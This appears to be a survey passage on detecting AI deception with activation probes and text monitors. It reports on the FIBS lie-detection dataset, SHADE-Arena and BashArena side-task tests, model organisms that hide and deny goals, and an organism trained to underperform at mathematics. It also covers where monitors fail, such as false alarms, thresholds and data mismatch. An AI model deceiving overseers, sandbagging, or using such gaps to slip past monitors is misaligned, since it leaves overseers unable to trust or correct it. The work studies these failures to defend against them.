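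In practice, two autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well even when one gives far fewer plausible explanations. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained one autoencoder in the standard way and started another from implausible explanations. Their final reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the standard autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

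Private codes don't seem to explain the poor results in Denamganaï's own tests. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, yet it was no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor at using Qwen's explanations to tell true accounts from false ones. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points when the true accounts kept their original wording. Another model's reconstructor may therefore miss something in Gemma's explanations, but even Gemma's own did badly.

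### Controls for a claim of privileged access

A monitor has *privileged access* if the activations give it something it couldn't have got from the text with the same resources. A monitor can also score well for several other reasons, and each needs its own control.

| Other cause of a good score | Control |
|---|---|
| The text gives the behaviour away | A text-only monitor with the same capacity and labels |
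| The two groups differ in format or vocabulary | The same formats and words in both groups |
| The model's confidence predicts the behaviour | Answer probabilities given to both monitors |
| The reader answers from its own knowledge | Facts that only one of the two models has learned |
| The false answers look false | Activations from a different conversation |

Conditional V-information combines the first three, since it gives both monitors the text and the answer probabilities but gives only one the activations. The text-only monitor must be strong for the comparison to be useful. In Denamganaï's hint test, only the probe was trained on labels, and the language model that read the transcript was not, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much the activations added. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a monitor trained on the transcripts using the same labels.

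Random-label control tasks don't replace any of these, because they measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe that detects a telltale word in the prompt can easily pass such a task.

The cleanest design keeps the text the same and varies only the model's internal state or weights, as in later experiments where probes separate identical denials. A text-only monitor then scores exactly 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from the activations. Researchers still need a source of labels, such as a second run without the hint or a model whose training they control. Neither is available for most of what an overseer wants to know, such as what a model is planning.

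An overseer may still want to run a monitor that fails these controls. A linear probe that picks up incriminating words takes much less compute than a second language model that rereads every transcript, and it will catch many of the same cases. It can't serve as a backup for the text monitor, because both will tend to miss a model whose text contains nothing incriminating.

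## Experiments that vary the capacity of the monitor

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) measures how much better a richer probe performs than a linear one by training four kinds of probe on an unusually large dataset. The probes are meant to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false.

It is hard to establish what a model believes, so in nearly all the training examples the model contradicts something earlier in the same conversation or a well-known fact. For instance, a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood *contextual* if the transcript alone is enough to show that it is false. A false denial of a hidden goal is *introspective*, because labeling it false depends on facts about the model that the transcript may not contain.

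### The dataset and the probes

The dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a falsehood. About three quarters are existing conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The reply "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so a probe can't do well just by associating "Yes" with honesty. The rest include transcripts of deception games and of models under pressure to lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Models other than the monitored one wrote almost all of the transcripts, so the monitored model mostly processes falsehoods that it didn't generate.

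All four probes use activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

- The **linear ensemble** trains one linear probe per layer on a single token and averages their outputs.
- The **multilayer ensemble** does the same with probes that have 256 hidden units.
- The **covariance probe** joins the six layers' activations at each token, compresses them, and uses their average over the tokens and the way they vary together.
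- The **axial probe** is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers, four times over.

In most tests, the researchers add a follow-up question to the transcript and fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two replies. Both ensembles use activations from only the end of the reply, while the other two probes use activations from the whole question and reply. Since the question and reply are only a sentence or two, a probe can use information about a long transcript only if the monitored model has carried it forward to those tokens.

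### Capacity, span and training data

The main test used *SHADE-Arena*, in which an AI agent does a job for a user while secretly pursuing a side task. For example, an agent repaying a user's friends after a holiday is also told to send $5,000 to a stranger. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 14 scenarios, 25 times with the side task and 25 times without. A language model marked the first step that served the side task. That step and every later one counted as positive, and all other steps as negative.

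The table gives each probe's size and its AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B, then the percentage of positive SHADE-Arena steps it caught on two other models when it wrongly flagged 1% of negative steps. (For the ensembles, the AUROC is the average of the six one-layer probes.)

| Probe | Weights | Held-out AUROC | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
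| Linear ensemble | 24,582 | 0.925 | 16.4 | 45.6 |
| Multilayer ensemble | 6,294,534 | 0.956 | 30.5 | 39.2 |
| Covariance | 3,178,881 | 0.997 | 64.5 | 29.1 |
| Axial | 7,347,969 | 0.998 | 61.2 | 29.9 |

The two ensembles read the same activations, so the difference in their performance comes from capacity. Increasing the number of weights from 25,000 to 6.3 million raises the held-out AUROC by 0.03. The covariance probe has half as many weights as the multilayer ensemble, but it reads more tokens and combines the layers, and it gains a further 0.04. On Kimi K3 it also catches twice as many positive steps. A probe's inputs and the way it combines layers therefore seem to matter more than its number of weights, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading more tokens from the effect of combining the layers.

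The order reverses on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The axial probe is again the best of the four on held-out FIBS transcripts from this model, with an AUROC of 0.9985 against 0.969 for the linear probes, yet it catches far fewer side-task steps. It seems to have learned something about the training transcripts that doesn't carry over to agents. An overseer who chose a probe for this model by its held-out score would have picked the axial probe, even though it is worse at catching side tasks.

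More training data helped nearly everywhere, but usually not by much. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full training set of 153,000 raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.01 or less in ten of the twelve combinations of probe and model. The largest gain was 0.175, for the multilayer ensemble on Kimi K3, perhaps partly because the ensemble's training settings had been tuned on another model and suited Kimi K3 poorly.

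Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained 640 probes to separate the effect of the number of transcripts from the effect of their variety. With 6,000 transcripts, using several sources instead of one often raised the average AUROC, by up to 0.05. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 sources to 28 changed it by at most 0.005.

The size of the monitored model made a larger difference. All four probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. On a separate test where a hint had swayed some answers, the covariance and axial probes also wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers from the two models with the fewest active weights, although their thresholds had been set to flag 5% of honest training transcripts. The linear ensemble caught at most 42% of the lies on any model when the reasoning was removed. With larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and wrongly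 flagged no more than 7% of honest answers.

### Probes against text monitors

On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena, a similar test with 628 programming and system-administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The text monitors were language models that saw the agent's actions and tool results, but not its reasoning, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

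The monitors differ only slightly in AUROC, but their detection rates differ greatly when the false-positive rate is low. The next table gives the percentage of positive BashArena steps that each monitor caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The agent's own model, reading text | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35 | 42 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51 | 0 | 66 |
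| Kimi K3 | 48 | 76 | 92 |

Nemotron's zero comes from coarse scoring. It gave the maximum score of 100 to just over 1% of the negative steps, so any threshold that flagged steps at all would exceed the 1% limit on false alarms. A monitor with finer scores might have caught many of the positive steps. GPT-6.1 Sol also did slightly better than the best probe on Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, catching 65.1% of positive steps compared with the probe's 64.5%.

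The comparison also favours the probes in two ways. The probes were trained on 153,000 labelled transcripts, while the text monitors had only a written instruction. The agent's instructions for the side task were also in its system prompt, which influenced the activations but was not available to the text monitors. A probe that detected only those instructions would also flag every step before the agent began the side task, and these steps count as negatives. They make up about a third of the negatives on Qwen3.5-397B, so such a probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.83. The probe therefore detects more than the prompt, but how much the prompt helps is unknown.

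Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the text monitors as orders of magnitude more expensive to run than the axial probe. Kimi K3, one of the text monitors, has 2.8 trillion parameters, though it uses only some of them on each token, and it writes out an assessment of each step. The axial probe has about 7 million weights. It applies most of them separately to each layer, but still adds well under 1% to the computation Qwen3.5-397B needs per token.

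That excludes the compute needed to produce the activations. For the Qwen and Nemotron models, the standard prompt format drops the agent's earlier reasoning once the follow-up question is added. The result differs from the transcript the agent saw while working, so the overseer has to run the shortened transcript through the model again. This still takes much less compute than having a second large model write an assessment of every step. Oldfield and colleagues' replay experiments suggest that recomputing activations loses little information.

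Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use. An honest BashArena run by Qwen3.5-397B has about 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, more than half of the honest runs would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share, but someone or something would still have to check each one.

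Companies have also designed probes for their products. According to *Telling FIBS*, Google's work on probes for Gemini (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) builds on probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and modifies them to be more reliable on long inputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of several layers, applies a linear classifier, and updates the score as the text arrives. The axial probe instead learns to combine information across both tokens and layers.

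### The same denial from two models

Introspective falsehoods are a better test of what activations add. Hollinsworth and colleagues used *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a problem so that they can study it. Two organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it and is lying. The transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed, yet the axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

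The two organisms have different weights, so their activations would differ even if neither was lying. A probe trained on these denials could score perfectly by recognising which model it was reading. This probe was trained on FIBS transcripts, whose labels don't indicate either organism's goal, so it could not have learned from them that one model was the liar. But one organism's training could still have raised all of that organism's probe scores for a reason unrelated to lying, which would produce the same result.

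One way to rule this out is to compare a single organism's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other goals, so that the model's identity is the same in both sets. Across eight organisms, the axial probe's median AUROC on this comparison was 0.91. However, the questions now differ between the sets, since only the false denials answer questions about the organism's own goal.

The most informative control uses an organism called *bird-labs*, whose system prompt labels the user as an "enterprise" or "free" customer. For enterprise customers, the organism steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free customers, it behaves like the original model. Both conditions use the same weights and questions, and differ only in one word of the system prompt.

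| Customer | Denials of the Bird Labs goal | AUROC against true denials of other goals | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | False | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | True | 0.745 | 2% |

A probe that only recognised the organism would have flagged both sets of denials. The word "enterprise" cannot explain the result by itself either, since true denials of other goals under the same label scored low. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something connected with the lie. But if truthfulness were the only influence on the score, the AUROC for free customers would be near 0.5. It was 0.745, so the probe still scores denials about Bird Labs somewhat higher than denials about other goals, perhaps because of the topic or because a trace of the goal remains.

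A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these denials. The researchers asked the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This *self-report* requires access to output probabilities, but not to training data or activations. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was also 0.91. When each method was set to flag 2% of true denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the false ones and the self-report caught 39%.

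The probes were also useful when the overseer lacked background knowledge. Models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive subjects, and an overseer with only such models as text monitors might not notice the falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues used an outside model to label answers to 90 questions. They kept only the clearest cases, leaving out every answer that the outside model found neither clearly false nor clearly truthful. With thresholds set on the training data, the axial and covariance probes flagged all of Kimi K3's false answers and none of its truthful ones. The multilayer ensemble caught 43% of the false answers and the linear ensemble 17%.

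### Hidden goals that earlier probes missed

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained seven of the eight organisms for *Did you lie?*, a study with much less encouraging results. They wanted to address a problem with earlier tests. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. In either case the model isn't lying, so a lie detector should not flag it.

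Cooney and colleagues' organisms write out the hidden belief in their reasoning and then deny it to the user. One believes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers tested whether such beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. The organisms built on Qwen3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases, and the ones trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of mathematics questions.

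They tried four detectors on these organisms and on models that had only been told to lie. Two were activation probes. The first was trained on true and false statements made under honest or deceptive instructions. The second, called Did-You-Lie, used activations at the token where the model answered the question "did you lie?". The third detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was a language model that read the tested model's reasoning. The table gives medians, with the score on prompted lies first in each pair.

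| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

The language model reading the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this score is partly an artefact, because they kept only organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief.

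The probe trained on statements still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, no longer fell between the two groups. In Xu's three-part split, at least some of the shortfall was utilisation, since the same probe would have been more accurate with a better threshold.

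Hollinsworth and colleagues later reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. When they replaced the axial probe with a linear probe on a single layer, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they used. At the best of these layers, the probe's design accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest comes from other differences, including the training data and the choice of honest answers for comparison, and they haven't measured these effects separately.

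In that comparison, the context still contained the organism's reasoning, which often includes an explicit statement of the goal. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the four kinds of probe had nearly identical medians, between 0.89 and 0.91 across all eight organisms. The follow-up question may cause the monitored model to combine the relevant information itself, leaving less for the probe to do. The strong results of the self-report fit this explanation.

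The later results show that the organisms' activations held more evidence of the lies than an overseer might have concluded from Cooney and colleagues' results alone. Mahran's warning about failed probes concerns the information a probe discards, but a probe can also fail because of its training data, its threshold or the question put to the model.

The same difficulty affects Hollinsworth and colleagues' worst result. On the organism that underperforms at mathematics, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 5% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. An Activation Oracle, the kind of activation reader described in the previous section, had a higher AUROC (0.80) but caught only 6%. The researchers suggest that the organism may not believe it has the goal when someone asks about it without context. They point out that, in its reasoning, it tends to write "I am trained to underperform"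 instead of "I underperform".

To test this, they put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, so that the organism had just answered a mathematics question badly before denying that it ever does so. The AUROC rose to 0.93. However, the bad answer gives the probe evidence in the text, so the falsehood is no longer purely introspective. The result fits their explanation, but it also fits a probe that can't detect this lie without a clue in the conversation. An overseer should not read the original low scores as evidence that the organism was honest.

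### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Extra capacity helps little if a probe has learned the wrong distinction. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several small probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. A *subspace* probe reduced the activations to two dimensions, meant to separate a statement's truth from the presence of a negation. A quadratic probe could also use products of pairs of activations, which a linear probe lacks in the exclusive-or example.

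The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with probes two thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for a linear probe trained on half of the test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question.

| Kind of lie | Linear | Subspace | Quadratic | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
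| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe did worse than the linear one on three of the four tests, and the subspace probe gave only a small gain on the gender test. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe raised the AUROC for denials of dangerous knowledge from 0.35 to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether such differences were statistically significant.

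The last column shows that a linear probe had enough capacity to detect three of the four kinds of lie, given suitable training examples. The follow-up question can't explain this result, because a probe applied to the same kind of question but trained on the general dataset scored between 0.12 and 0.55. Some of the high scores may reflect wording specific to each dataset. Even so, the main obstacle in these tests was the probes' training data.

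The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13, which means it mostly scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the probe may have learned a feature that is common in the training lies but rarer in these denials than in the honest answers. For example, the honest answers here admit to dangerous knowledge, and a probe could react to that alarming content. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between their training and test data probably contributes to the result.

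The best layer also changed with the kind of lie. On wrong answers to dangerous questions, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model but 0.31 two thirds of the way through. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best option for any test. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that using more sources rarely hurt, but their smallest training sets were three times as large and their data covered many more settings. An overseer that has few labels but knows which kinds of lie to expect may do better by matching its training data to them.

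### More computation for text monitors

A monitor's capacity also matters for text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on how informative the model's output is and how much of that information the monitor can extract. They give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor doesn't understand French.

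Guan and colleagues' monitors all read text, not activations. They score each monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. The first section's probe, which caught 80% of motivated responses and cleared 90% of the rest, would score 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

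Some of the tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. The monitor is told that the hint was present even when it was absent, because otherwise its instructions might reveal which run it was reading.

GPT-5 Thinking was a considerably better monitor with access to only the model's chain of thought than with access to only its actions and final answers. It did best with access to all three. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so an overseer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

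Guan and colleagues also varied how much computation the monitor used. When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, letting the monitor reason for longer improved its score, and the improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities, but measures it with one monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and uses a second as a check. The score can still show whether a model is becoming easier or harder for that monitor to read. But if the score falls, the model may be revealing less, or it may be writing in a way that only a stronger monitor can follow.

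An overseer can also get more information by asking the monitored model follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues did this and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about those questions. In preliminary tests, this substantially improved detection in many of their environments.
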